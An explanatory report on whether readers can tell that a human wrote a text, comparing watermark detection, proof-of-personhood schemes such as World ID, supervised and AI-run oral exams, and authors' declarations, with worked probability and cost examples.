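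In a made-up example, a magazine receives 100 human essays and 100 AI essays, each 200 tokens long, and checks them all for watermarks. Fifty of the AI essays come unedited from a model that watermarks its text, 30 come from the same model with a quarter of the words changed, and 20 come from a model that doesn't use watermarks. At OpenAI's detection rates, the check would find no watermark in about 55 of the AI essays and 99 of the human ones. An essay with no detected watermark would therefore have a 64% chance of being human, up from 50% before the check.

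That gain shrinks as people adapt. If only 10 of the AI essays come unedited from the marked model, 50 are edited and 40 are from the unmarked model, the chance falls to 54%. Longer essays would make the watermark easier to find, but they wouldn't help detect essays from the unmarked model.

Most readers can't make this check anyway. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts such as researchers, journalists and regulators, because the results may mislead the public. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) says that access will start with researchers and calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. A letter therefore looks the same to Tomas whether or not it has a watermark. If he has heard that the law now requires AI text to carry one, he may trust a letter more because he sees no mark, although he has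 learned nothing about the letter.

Official receipts could make this worse. The code requires companies to provide, on request, a signed copy of a detection result that includes a hash of the text and the time of the check. If the detectors become public, a student could attach a receipt showing that OpenAI's detector found no watermark in her essay. The receipt would be genuine and hard to forge, but a classmate who had used a different company's model to write his essay could get one too.

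*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a visible AI label made news headlines seem less accurate to readers, even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. This gives honest users of AI a reason to avoid labels and dishonest users more to gain by removing them. Unlabelled text may then look better by comparison without being any more likely to be human.

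Zhang and colleagues want to show readers what supports a text's claims rather than who wrote it. In their study of 81 people, participants without this information rated fabricated summaries about as highly as accurate ones. With an indicator of how much evidence supported each summary, the ratings differed by more than four points, but the researchers had set the indicator to be correct every time. When they tested an automated version on 200 AI answers, it was barely better than chance at spotting the false ones. Even a perfect version would help readers judge whether a claim is true, but it would not tell Tomas who wrote his letter.

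## Does proof of personhood say anything about who wrote the words?

Proof of personhood is attached to an account, unlike signatures and watermarks, which are attached to a text. It is a way to show that the account belongs to a real and distinct human, ideally without revealing who that is. It addresses only the least demanding part of the claim "a human wrote this", which is that a person is there at all.

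### One actor posing as a crowd

The problem these schemes address is older than fluent AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, and bots submitted nearly 18 million. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites this as one of many cases in which somebody posed as many people, a tactic computer scientists call a Sybil attack. It can swing an online vote or let one customer claim the same free trial repeatedly. Banning one of the accounts achieves little if its owner can quickly open another.

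Labour used to limit such schemes, because somebody had to write the comments and answer the replies. AI now does most of that work. It also gets past older defences, since it solves CAPTCHAs (distorted-letter puzzles) and can produce a convincing selfie of a person holding a driving licence. Phone numbers and email addresses don't help much either, because one person can collect dozens. Adler and colleagues therefore rely on AI's inability to turn up in person or break good cryptography.

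### Two requirements

Adler and colleagues call their version of the proof a personhood credential, and they set two requirements for any system that issues one.

The first is that an issuer gives each person at most one credential, so it needs a way to recognise somebody who already has one. It also needs an expiry date or regular re-checks, so that the credential stays with its owner.

The second is that nobody can link a holder's activities through the credential. She appears at each website under a separate pseudonym. The issuer can't see where she uses the credential, and two websites can't discover that they share a user, even if they and the issuer pool their records.

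The two requirements are in tension, since the issuer has to remember enough about Ruth to refuse her a second credential without being able to track her online. A single issuer would restrict fake accounts most tightly, but it would hold a great deal of power. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person. If a forum accepts four issuers, a determined person can open four accounts, but not thousands.

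### How an issuer knows you are new

Every issuer has to start with some evidence that an applicant is a person it hasn't already enrolled. Adler and colleagues disagree among themselves about which evidence is best.

| Evidence | Why it limits people to one credential | Who may miss out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | The state has already checked who the person is | About 850 million people with no official document | Stolen or faked documents |
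| Biometrics | A scanner compares a body feature with everyone enrolled before | People whose eyes or fingers scan badly, or who live far from a scanner | Everyone has to trust the scanner and its operator |
| Social vouching | Existing members confirm that they know the applicant | People who know no members | Friends can vouch for people who don't exist |
| Attendance in person | Everyone collects a credential at the same hour, and nobody can be in two places | People who are ill, at work or far away | Organisers can hand out extras |

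Government identity covers the most people, but its strength depends on how the issuer checks it. A passport shows that its holder once went through an official process, but a picture of a passport shows much less, because criminals sell pictures of strangers holding their passports. Unchained's *World opens ProveKit to developers* describes a dark-web service offering scans of more than 153 million US and Canadian driving licences, apparently stolen from a company that verified identities.

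Vouching relies on neither a government nor a biometric scanner, but it has been slow to spread. Proof of Humanity, in which existing members vouch for new ones, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022. The iris-scanning project Worldcoin, since renamed World, had announced 6 million sign-ups by July 2024.

### World ID, from the eye to the website

World's scanner, the Orb, is about the size of a football. This account combines an older Worldcoin white paper with the *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026) from Tools for Humanity, the company that develops the system. Suppose Ruth enrols.

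1. She installs an app, which creates a secret key and a matching public key on her phone.
2. She shows the Orb a code on her screen. The Orb checks that it is looking at a live person and photographs her face and both irises.
3. The Orb turns the iris pictures into an iris code, a string of 0s and 1s. It sends a signed and encrypted copy of the data to her phone and deletes its own copy.
4. Other computers compare her iris code with those of everyone who enrolled earlier. Two pictures of one eye never produce exactly the same code, so the computers count the positions at which two codes differ. If very few differ, the eye is already enrolled and the system refuses her.
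5. If she is new, the system adds her public key to a public list on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger of which many computers hold copies. The list contains no names.

Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reproduces a statement from the developers that the comparison in step 4 doesn't expose the iris code. The system encrypts the code and sends it to several parties, who do the comparison together although none of them can read the code. The older white paper described a service that stored the codes.

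Ruth can now use her World ID on a website.

6. A forum asks for proof and sends an identifier for itself and for the action, such as opening an account.
7. Ruth's phone computes a zero-knowledge proof that she holds the secret key to one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which one.
8. The phone also combines her secret key with the forum's identifier to produce a code called a nullifier. The same key and identifier always give the same nullifier, so if the forum has seen it before, it refuses her a second account.

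A toy version of step 8 shows how a site can recognise Ruth without other sites being able to link her to it. Say her secret is 41, the forum's identifier is 5 and a shop's is 8. Her phone multiplies the secret by the identifier, divides by 97 and sends the remainder, so the forum receives 11 and the shop receives 37. If she tries to open another forum account, the forum receives 11 again. Either site could work out the 41 from arithmetic this simple, so the real system uses a hash function that nobody knows how to reverse.

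*Incognito Actions*, from an earlier version of Worldcoin's developer documentation, lists what a website receives: a pointer to the current list, the nullifier, the proof itself and the verification level. The website doesn't learn Ruth's name, see her iris code or find out anything about how she writes.

World ID 4.0, which World announced in April 2026, generates a separate single-use nullifier for each check, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. A site that needs to recognise a returning user can open a session with her, which lets it confirm that it is still dealing with the same World ID, according to notes in World's code at Docs.rs' *world-id-primitives 0.9.0*.

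The white paper also describes an optional field for a message, such as the holder's choice in a vote. A forum could put the hash of a post there, and the proof would then cover those exact words. But this would prove no more about who composed them than a digital signature does.

### How far it has spread

Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports the company's count of about 17.9 million World ID sign-ups by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. More than 99% of North Americans therefore don't have a World ID, so a missing one is almost no evidence against an account.

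World offers three levels of verification: a selfie, a government document and a visit to an Orb. Each company chooses which level to require, so a "verified" user may only have taken a selfie, a kind of check that Adler and colleagues already considered vulnerable to AI. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that the strongest level still requires an Orb.

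Tinder lets users show that a real person is behind a profile, and the e-signature company Docusign has been testing World ID to confirm that a human is behind a signature. In October 2026, World made its badge for Zoom video calls generally available to business customers. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the system matches the Orb's picture of a face against a fresh selfie and frames from the call. Anyone in the meeting can see the badge, which by default lasts 24 hours after a single check, though employers can extend that to 30 days.

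The first firms to try World's product include Bain Capital, VanEck Funds and Pantera Capital. Bain Capital's crypto arm and Pantera have also bought WLD, World's cryptocurrency. Dina (2026) reports in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* that Pantera led the July sale of WLD. These investments make the two firms' interest weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would be. World presented the product to banks in October but named no bank as a customer.

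### A person holds the credential, but who wrote the post?

None of the eight steps involves the wording of a post. An Orb check, like the forum's photograph with today's date, is excellent evidence against an AI agent with no human behind it, but no evidence against Ruth pasting in posts a chatbot wrote.

The Zoom badge also doesn't show who wrote the words. A fund manager whose face matches the Orb's picture may be reading a model's sentences from another window.

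Adler and colleagues don't claim that proof of personhood shows who wrote the words. They expect some people to verify a dating profile and then hand it to an AI agent to deceive its matches. A dating site that forbids this may struggle to notice, although it could look for signs such as an account active at all hours. They argue that the credential limits how many profiles the deceiver can run at once.

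### Lending, selling and delegating

A personhood credential limits how many accounts one person can run only while it stays with its owner. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to bots. Bots already get past CAPTCHAs in a similar way, by sending the puzzles to human solvers for a fraction of a cent each.

Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million in 2022, so its size is very uncertain. They also cite a resale market for fraudulent social media accounts. Buyers in these markets want accounts that pass as genuine, so accounts with a personhood check attached would clearly be useful to them.

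World's answer is to check the holder again. Worldcoin's *World ID implementing PoP at scale*, part of the older white paper, set out two methods: comparing a new selfie with the face image on the phone, or having the user return to an Orb. The face check is now part of the Zoom product. It should stop a phone thief, but it is much less use against a willing lender, who can take the selfie herself and hand the account back to the borrower.

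World now officially supports some delegation. By March 2026 it had released AgentKit, a toolkit that lets a verified person link their World ID to an AI agent. World calls the result a "human-backed agent", according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that the toolkit works with common agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

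Proof of personhood is meant for rationing. A World Foundation engineer interviewed in DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human* gives ticket sales as an example. If agents can pay, charging them won't stop one buyer's agents from taking all the tickets, so the seller needs a limit per human. The search company Exa already has one. According to its *What is AgentKit?*, each verified person gets 100 free requests a month, shared among all the agents that person backs.

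A reader who wants human-written text gets close to the opposite from a human-backed agent. AgentLair (2026), a service through which agents send email, gives an agent with a verified human behind it three free emails, then charges a cent for each. The verification shows that a unique person authorised the agent, but that person may never have read the email.

An agent that presents a delegated proof reveals that it is an agent. But consumer agents can also send email from their owners' accounts, and then nothing reveals that an agent sent it. If Ruth verified her account last year and her agent emails Tomas from it today, the email appears to come from a verified human.

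### A price on scale

What remains is a limit on volume, which works as a price. The figures here are invented. Suppose a spammer can rent a credential for $30 a month, and a review site allows 300 posts a month for each one. Renting then adds $30 ÷ 300, or 10 cents, to the cost of a post. The text itself costs next to nothing, so the price depends on the limit that the site sets:

| Posts allowed per credential each month | Rent added to each post | Result for a spammer who earns 2 cents a post |
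|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.1 cents | gains 1.9 cents |
| 3,000 | 1 cent | gains 1 cent |
| 300 | 10 cents | loses 8 cents |
| 30 | $1 | loses 98 cents |

Most honest reviewers write fewer than ten posts a day, so a limit of 300 a month wouldn't affect them. A limit of 30 would start to restrict them.

Proof of personhood is a credible signal against a spammer, but it doesn't stop someone who wants to post one false review worth $200 to him. He could rent a credential for $30 and come out $170 ahead, though he probably won't, because he can use his own at no extra cost.

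Moderation can raise the price of renting a credential. If the site bans a rented credential after 50 posts on average, the rent rises to 60 cents a post. A lender who uses the site herself will also charge for the risk of losing access, which is greater than with other rented accounts because the same issuer won't give her a second credential.

Daily re-checks add little to the cost of using a borrowed account. If a site requires a new selfie every day, and each takes the lender a minute at $12 an hour, the checks add 20 cents a day, or 2 cents a post at ten posts a day. Requiring a selfie before every post would add 20 cents to each, but honest users would also have to stop for a minute every time.

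The limit works best when each person needs to act only once. If the 2017 consultation had accepted one comment per credential, 18 million fake comments at $30 each would have cost $540 million. They would also have required about as many credentials as World had issued by April 2026.

### Objections

Privacy is the most common complaint about World, and losing iris data is worse than losing a password because nobody can change their iris. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered the project to stop scanning in May 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". Authorities in Spain and Portugal also moved against its data collection that year, and Indonesia suspended the project in 2025. Tools for Humanity replies that the Orb keeps the data for only the seconds it needs, after which only the user has a copy. World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada,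 told Fortune that the system is open source and auditable (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*).

That is a reasonable answer about storage, but it doesn't cover every way of identifying a user. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that websites can still track people through their browsers, regardless of what the credential hides. The older white paper described a small leak in its own system, where a service that helped phones build their proofs could connect a user's internet address to her public key.

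Another objection is that people haven't freely agreed to the scan. World has given its cryptocurrency to those who enrol. Kenya's High Court ruled in May 2025 that the project had obtained consent through this inducement, and ordered the deletion of the biometric data collected there. In October 2025 the Philippines' privacy regulator also concluded that the tokens made users' consent invalid. Adler and colleagues had already noted that tokens complicate the relationship between issuers and holders. Their general remedy is to make credentials optional and keep basic services open to people without them. But staff may find it hard to refuse a scan when their employer has arranged for an Orb in the office.

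Some people can't take part even if they want to. Forrester warns that eye disorders may make iris recognition less accurate. Adler and colleagues point to refugees and others with no identity documents, but reply that people whom one kind of issuer can't serve can use another, and that credentials could help some of the 3.3 billion people who have no official digital identity. World offers its lower levels of verification to people who can't reach an Orb, but these provide weaker evidence.

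The objection about power is harder to answer. Whoever runs an issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. The older white paper calls the Orb the only component users have to trust, but it is an important one. Sam Altman's position adds to the unease, since he runs OpenAI, whose models help make fake people easy to create, and co-founded the company that sells the remedy. Three authors of Adler's paper were also at OpenAI, although the paper endorses no particular scheme.

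Adler and colleagues propose outside audits and competing issuers. World has published its protocol so that any app can use it, and the engineer in the DefiLlama interview says other companies can now build their own apps for holding a World ID. Neither step changes who decides whether an eye has already been registered.

If credentials become widespread, people without one could also be harder to believe. Adler and colleagues expect that readers may discount people who choose not to verify, or even dismiss what they write as disinformation. A dissident who writes every word herself but won't risk a scan could then look less human than a verified account run by an AI agent.

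## How much does writing or speaking under observation prove?

A verified account doesn't show who wrote its posts, and the obvious way to find out is to watch the person write. In spring 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, came close to testing how much observation matters. After a shooting on campus, he allowed take-home exams for the first time, and the midterm average in his mathematical economics course was 96, compared with past averages ranging from the 60s to the 80s. *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) reports that ChatGPT solved one problem in the same odd, convoluted way as many of the students. Serrano then announced that the final would be in person and that the midterm would count only if the marks on the two exams were similar.

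Austin (2026), in *Scores Fell 50% When College Professor Made Students Take In-Person Final*, reports that after the professor required an in-person final, 18 of the 86 students who had signed up dropped the course and nine more didn't attend the final. The rest averaged 48.

The fall from 96 to 48 is a poor measure of cheating, because a supervised exam is harder than one with unlimited time. The departures are better evidence. Of the 40 students with perfect midterm marks, 22 left, compared with five of the others, or about one in nine. In Spence's terms, the students who left found the new signal too hard to send, so they went without an invigilator having to catch anyone.

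### What a hidden helper costs

Someone cheating on an essay at home can question a model for as long as she likes and check its answer before anyone sees it. In an exam room, she has to get the question to a helper and the answer back unnoticed while writing at a normal pace. She has to do this again at every exam, and anyone who catches her will already know who she is.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pass is worth $1,000 to a student who can't earn one, that hidden equipment costs her $10 per exam, and that expulsion would cost her $20,000. She loses money on average by cheating once the chance of getting caught exceeds about one in twenty. If the chance is one in ten, a student who cheats in 20 exams avoids being caught only 12% of the time. If the chance is one in 200 for essays written at home, the expected penalty is $100 an essay, and she would cheat on 20 essays without being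 caught about 90% of the time.

Cheating in an exam hall may be getting harder to detect, though. In November 2026, Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, asked exam boards how they are responding to wearable devices with built-in AI, in its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments*. It wants them to train invigilators by summer 2027 to spot the devices.

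### Back to the exam room

Universities are moving the same way. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to 'protect sector's reputation'* (2026) reports that in November 2026 England's university regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), set out how it expects institutions to keep assessment secure, which in many cases will mean testing without AI. European business schools are switching to pen and paper and to oral defences, according to the same publication's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026).

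Some of the demand for observed assessment comes from students, as The College Fix reports in *Stanford students demand in-class quizzes to combat AI cheating* (2026). Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), in *Making AI work for students*, write that many English students were frustrated that their universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. Signalling theory predicts this, since honest students gain from a test that cheats can't pass.

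### Oral exams for a dollar

Talking to each student is the most direct check and the hardest to scale. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop for computing teachers, notes that live questioning works however the student produced the submitted work, but that scale was the most consistent objection. Live questioning takes a lot of staff time. In a course of 628 students, giving each student two five-minute oral exams took about 180 staff hours, or 17 minutes per student. Another instructor spent 20 hours examining 40 people.

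Several universities have therefore tried having AI ask the questions. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a system developed after students at New York University handed in thoughtful project reports and then couldn't explain a single decision in them. The system talks to each student about her own project and then about a business case from the course. Three language models mark the transcript separately, then read each other's reasons and revise their marks. The system examined 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 the next spring.

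Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, examined 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. After handing in a program, each student had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines of it. The questions became harder after good answers and easier after bad ones. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, ran a typed exam with 11 students at the University of Illinois. One program talked to the student but had no access to the answers, so the student could not extract them, and a second, hidden program did the marking.

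The table compares prices, valuing staff time at the $25 an hour that Ipeirotis and Rizakos assume.

| Exam | Examiner's cost per student | Student's time |
|---|---|---|
| Two short human orals, 628 students | about $7 | 10 minutes |
| One human oral, 40 students | about $12.50 | up to 30 minutes |
| AI voice exam, New York University | under $1 for marking, about $3.40 with speech at full price | 22 to 30 minutes on average |
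| AI typed exam, Bar-Ilan | at most $1.37, plus a room with cameras | 16 minutes, plus the journey |
| AI typed exam, Illinois | about 25 cents | 20 minutes |

The Bar-Ilan results are the most informative. The submitted programs had a median score of 100 on automatic tests, so the tests hardly distinguished between students. On the third exercise, which the whole class took, students' exam scores were unrelated to the quality of their code (a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) but were correlated with their average grades across the degree (0.42). Questioning students therefore provided some information that working programs no longer provide. Sarne and colleagues didn't compare the exam marks with those of human examiners.

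Human marks aren't a perfect standard either. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 computing graders with a shared marking scheme showed almost no agreement. At New York University the three models gave identical marks on 29% of ratings in the first term, and on 74% after reading each other's reasons, though the marks they agreed on could still be wrong.

An early fault in the New York system also shows why the questions have to be unpredictable. Ipeirotis and Rizakos had told the model to pick one of eight business cases at random, but over one six-day stretch it picked the same case in six of seven exams. A student who can predict the question can memorise a chatbot's answer and recite it to any examiner. The researchers now use ordinary code to pick the case.

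### Explaining a text and having written it

When someone answers an unexpected question in writing under supervision, the result is nearly direct evidence that she chose the ideas and words. When she defends an essay she brought from home, she shows what she understands now, but she may have had a chatbot write the essay and then studied it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept this because a student who can answer any follow-up has learned the material, but an editor who had paid for the writer's own prose would object strongly.

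Two cases from Bar-Ilan, where the rules let students use AI, show the difference between understanding code and having written it. One student's code had strong signs of machine authorship, with the same pattern repeated across four files. The student still explained it step by step, and the system gave a mark of 92 and recorded authorship as "established". But the answers established only that the student knew the code well. Another student couldn't explain a line that ended a loop, and asked for a different question because they hadn't written that line.

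Failing to explain a text is weaker evidence of AI authorship than it looks. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study, from before ChatGPT, in which about a third of beginners whose programs worked struggled to explain their own code. Suppose that 90% of students who hand in AI code without reading it would struggle too (an invented figure). Struggling would then be only 2.7 times as common among them as among students who wrote their own, so a teacher who started at even odds should be 73% sure that a struggling student handed in AI code, which is far too uncertain to justify a finding of cheating.

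The same distinction applies to unscripted talk. An hour of hostile questions about his op-ed could have shown whether Druckenmiller understood and held its argument, but not who had phrased it or whether he had thought of it first. His understanding and belief were roughly what the *Journal*'s editor cared about.

### Interviews and work trials

There is less evidence that employers are returning to in-person meetings. An Ulster University survey of local employers found face-to-face recruitment re-emerging. Greenhouse, a hiring-software company, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers and found that more than half of employers had added a human interview, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). Some of those interviews may be video calls.

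Other employers are instead using AI to interview applicants, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite a field experiment with 70,000 applicants in which AI interviews raised job offers by 12% and retention by 16% to 18%. But *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a study that found AI interviewers can't tell when candidates exaggerate. Both findings can be true, because an interview can pick out people who will stay in a job without verifying what they say about themselves.

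A supervised work trial, the kind of signal Vaccari's applicants have to produce alone, tests the work itself, but it is expensive. If a trial costs an employer $100 in wages for half a day and $25 for an hour of a supervisor's time, trying out five finalists costs $625 and trying out 200 applicants costs $25,000. Most employers will therefore watch only a shortlist, drawn up from the letters and CVs that AI has made less informative. The trial keeps weak applicants from getting the job, but it doesn't help strong applicants who were left off the shortlist.

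### Through a screen

Remote observation proves much less, because the examiner sees only what one camera shows. In a survey by ISE, Britain's Institute of Student Employers, 61% of respondents cited candidates secretly using AI during interviews, more than any other kind of misconduct. Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) reports that 92% of employers in an ISE survey had suspected or confirmed misconduct of some kind. Both figures count employers, and one suspicious candidate is enough to put an employer in the 92%, so neither measures how common cheating is among candidates.

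The New York students took their exams at home and had to film themselves. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that filming can't rule out live coaching by a second AI, and that neither the transcript nor the video would expose a fluent student who repeated the AI's answers naturally.

As a hypothetical example, if 80% of qualified candidates and 10% of unqualified ones do well in person, doing well has a likelihood ratio of 8. If hidden help lets 50% of the unqualified do well on a video call, the ratio falls to 1.6. An interviewer who began at even odds would then be 62% sure that a candidate who did well is qualified, instead of 89%.

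Synthetic video raises a more basic doubt about whether the person on screen is the applicant. Identity checks are one response, and The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn't need to be the CIA* (2026) calls them a depressing consequence of the AI arms race in recruitment. Like the World ID badge on a Zoom call, these checks can confirm whose face is on screen, but not who composed the words that person speaks.

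According to Tech Times UK, a Manchester recruiter listens for delays, filler phrases and unnatural language as signs that a candidate is using AI. But a candidate who is nervous or translating in her head can produce all of these without AI.

### The handwritten letter

Nobody watches Ruth write to Tomas, but people treat a letter in ink somewhat as if it had been written under observation. How much her letter proves depends on how people produce such letters. If, out of 100 condolence letters in ink, the senders composed and handwrote 70, copied 25 by hand from a chatbot, and had a pen machine write five, then a letter picked at random would have a 95% chance of being one that somebody spent a quarter of an hour writing by hand, and a 70% chance of containing the sender's own words.

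Copying by hand reduces only the chance that the words are the sender's. If ten more senders switch from composing to copying, that chance falls to 60%, while the chance that the sender spent the time stays at 95%. Pen machines reduce both, unless Tomas can tell machine writing from handwriting. This is easier if he has spent years reading Ruth's handwritten notes on the office printer, because a generic machine script won't look like them.

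So even when AI could have composed the letter, it still shows that the writer spent time on it, and for a condolence letter that may be what matters. Tomas learns that Ruth set aside time just for him, but not whether she searched for the words. A teacher who asks for handwritten homework gets the same evidence but has much less use for it. A handwritten exam proves more only because an invigilator is watching, and a typed exam on a locked-down computer would prove as much.

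### What honest people pay

In the first New York cohort, 83% of the students who answered a survey found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. After the researchers replaced a voice that students found aggressive and greatly reduced how often the system asked several questions at once, the figure was 63%. Some students with accommodations for anxiety found the AI less stressful than other exams. But a live conversation puts people who stutter or formulate answers slowly at a disadvantage. One international student said the difficulty was "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English."

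Typing helps with some of these problems. Bar-Ilan students could revise an answer before sending it, choose Hebrew or English, and have 19 minutes instead of 16 if they were entitled to extra time. But keeping AI out of the room also takes help away from some students, since Fleming and Harrison-Graves found that AI tools remove barriers for some disabled students and some whose first language isn't English.

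Distance is harder to accommodate. The New York students could take the exam from home at any time in a nine-day window, and they praised this flexibility more than anything else. But it also makes hidden help possible. Someone who lives far from the campus or office must either pay to travel or give weaker proof than a rival who lives nearby.

Suspicion harms honest people even when nobody examines them. *'No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people'* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates they had mistaken for AI.

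The largest loss may be work that takes too long to supervise. In its letter, Ofqual says it is increasingly difficult to establish whether students wrote unsupervised extended work themselves, and promises proposals to change the coursework in A-level history and English, which pupils take at about 18. If a history essay takes 40 hours of reading and drafting, one-to-one supervision at $25 an hour would cost $1,000 per pupil.

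Critics think in-person exams are the wrong response to AI. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) takes its headline quote from Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, who considers such exams a poor test of students' skills. In *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, Rust (2026) argues that universities can meet the Office for Students' demand for integrity without scrapping coursework.

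Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest a compromise in which every written assignment comes with a short oral check, at a cost of about a dollar for ten minutes. That would keep the long essay and show whether the student understands it, though she could still have had a model write every sentence.

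## When can a declaration of human authorship be believed?

An oral check needs an examiner, and most readers never meet the writer, so they usually have only the writer's word that the work wasn't written by AI. In October 2026, a day after his publisher dropped him, the Quebec novelist Thélyson Orélien was still insisting that he had written his book himself (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026).

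On its own, "I wrote this myself" is weak evidence, since someone who had generated every chapter would say it too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 99% of honest authors and 95% of dishonest ones deny using AI when accused. A denial would then multiply the odds that the author is honest by only 1.04. The statement is more credible if the writer could lose something if caught lying, such as her reputation with readers or a contract she has signed.

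### What a writer gains by keeping quiet

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, showed 647 Americans an email in one of four imagined situations and asked what they thought of the sender. Some participants learned that the sender had written it, some that AI had generated it, and some that either was possible. The rest heard nothing about its origin.

People thought much worse of the sender when they knew that AI had generated the email than when they believed the sender had written the same words. But those who heard nothing judged the sender almost exactly as if a person had written it, although 46% of all the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks. Zhu and Molnar compare this with a simple rule for a reader who isn't sure:

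impression = (chance a person wrote it × impression if a person did) + (chance AI wrote it × impression if AI did)

Suppose a sender rates 6 if she wrote the message and 3 if AI did (invented scores). A reader who thinks AI writes 40% of such messages should give her 4.8. Participants who were told nothing about authorship in effect rated senders as if they had written the messages themselves, and even those who knew AI was a possibility rated them too highly. Molnar reports in The Conversation that his two experiments with Zhu had more than 1,300 participants in total, and that people who used AI at least every other day were no more suspicious by default than people who never used it.

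A writer who used AI therefore has a good reason to hide it. In the example, she loses 3 points if she admits it and none if she stays silent. An honest writer gains little from a declaration, because readers already assume she wrote the message. A declaration is worth making only when the audience is suspicious, as publishers and prize juries now are.

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, found a similar motive for hiding AI use. The 547 people in their study, who read a work email or social media post, considered it important for writers to disclose AI use but trusted the writing less when they learned of it. Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI under 21 pen names since 2025, advises authors not to disclose AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026). Amazon's self-publishing service requires authors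 to report it.

Disclosure doesn't always make the sender look worse, though. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, had people read a message from a fictional friend, John, who either apologised for a badly received event or blamed the reader for it. Half saw a note that AI had helped with parts of the message. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write this way, and the researchers calculated:

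score for warmth = warm rating ÷ (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means that a reader learns nothing about John from the message. The AI note moved both messages closer to 0.5, so the apology became weaker evidence of warmth and the blame became weaker evidence of coldness. In a second study, the note lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for brags and blame. A manager sending an unpleasant email might therefore be happy to say that AI helped. People have the most reason to hide AI's help when their messages are supposed to show kindness or care.

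### The price of a lie

Suppose, with invented figures, that a false declaration would earn a novelist $1,000 in extra sales and that exposure would cost her $20,000 in future work. Lying then pays if the chance of exposure is below 5%. The same calculation applies to the student hiding equipment in the exam hall, but nobody watches a novelist work, so her risk depends on what somebody can find out afterwards.

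Suppose somebody runs one in five books declared human-written through a detector, and every flag leads to exposure. The catch rates below are roughly those Pangram achieved in tests by Desai and colleagues, by Nakajima and Mizuno, and in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*.

| How the novelist produced the text | Detector catches | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does the lie pay? |
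|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight from a familiar model | 97% | 19% | $3,880 | no |
| Rewritten by an unfamiliar model | 20% | 4% | $800 | yes |
| Passed through a good humanizer | 4% | 0.8% | $160 | yes |

The penalty deters only the novelist who pastes in raw output. Checking every book wouldn't deter the novelist who uses a humanizer, because her expected loss would rise only to $800. Detectors may catch a larger share of AI-written novels than those tests suggest, because a novel contains much more text than the short documents tested.

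Exposure can also come late, and from something other than the wording. A 1% chance of exposure each year adds up to almost 10% over ten years. In Orélien's case, an anonymous account on X announced in September 2026 that Pangram attributed excerpts of his novel almost entirely to AI. A French magazine then found a sentence resembling an AI prompt in a 2023 text on his blog, according to MTL Blog's *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards* (2026). The Académie Goncourt removed the novel from consideration for its prize. His publisher, Boréal, did not accept the allegation until October, when it examined the metadata of some documents and concluded that AI had been used, according to Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026). Orélien says he used AI only for research.

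The size of the loss matters as much as the chance of exposure. If an author using a disposable pen name would lose only $500 in sales, even certain exposure won't deter a lie worth $1,000. Losing a book deal won't by itself deter an author who could only have got it by lying, because cancellation just puts her back where she started. Only her other losses, mainly to her reputation, would deter her.

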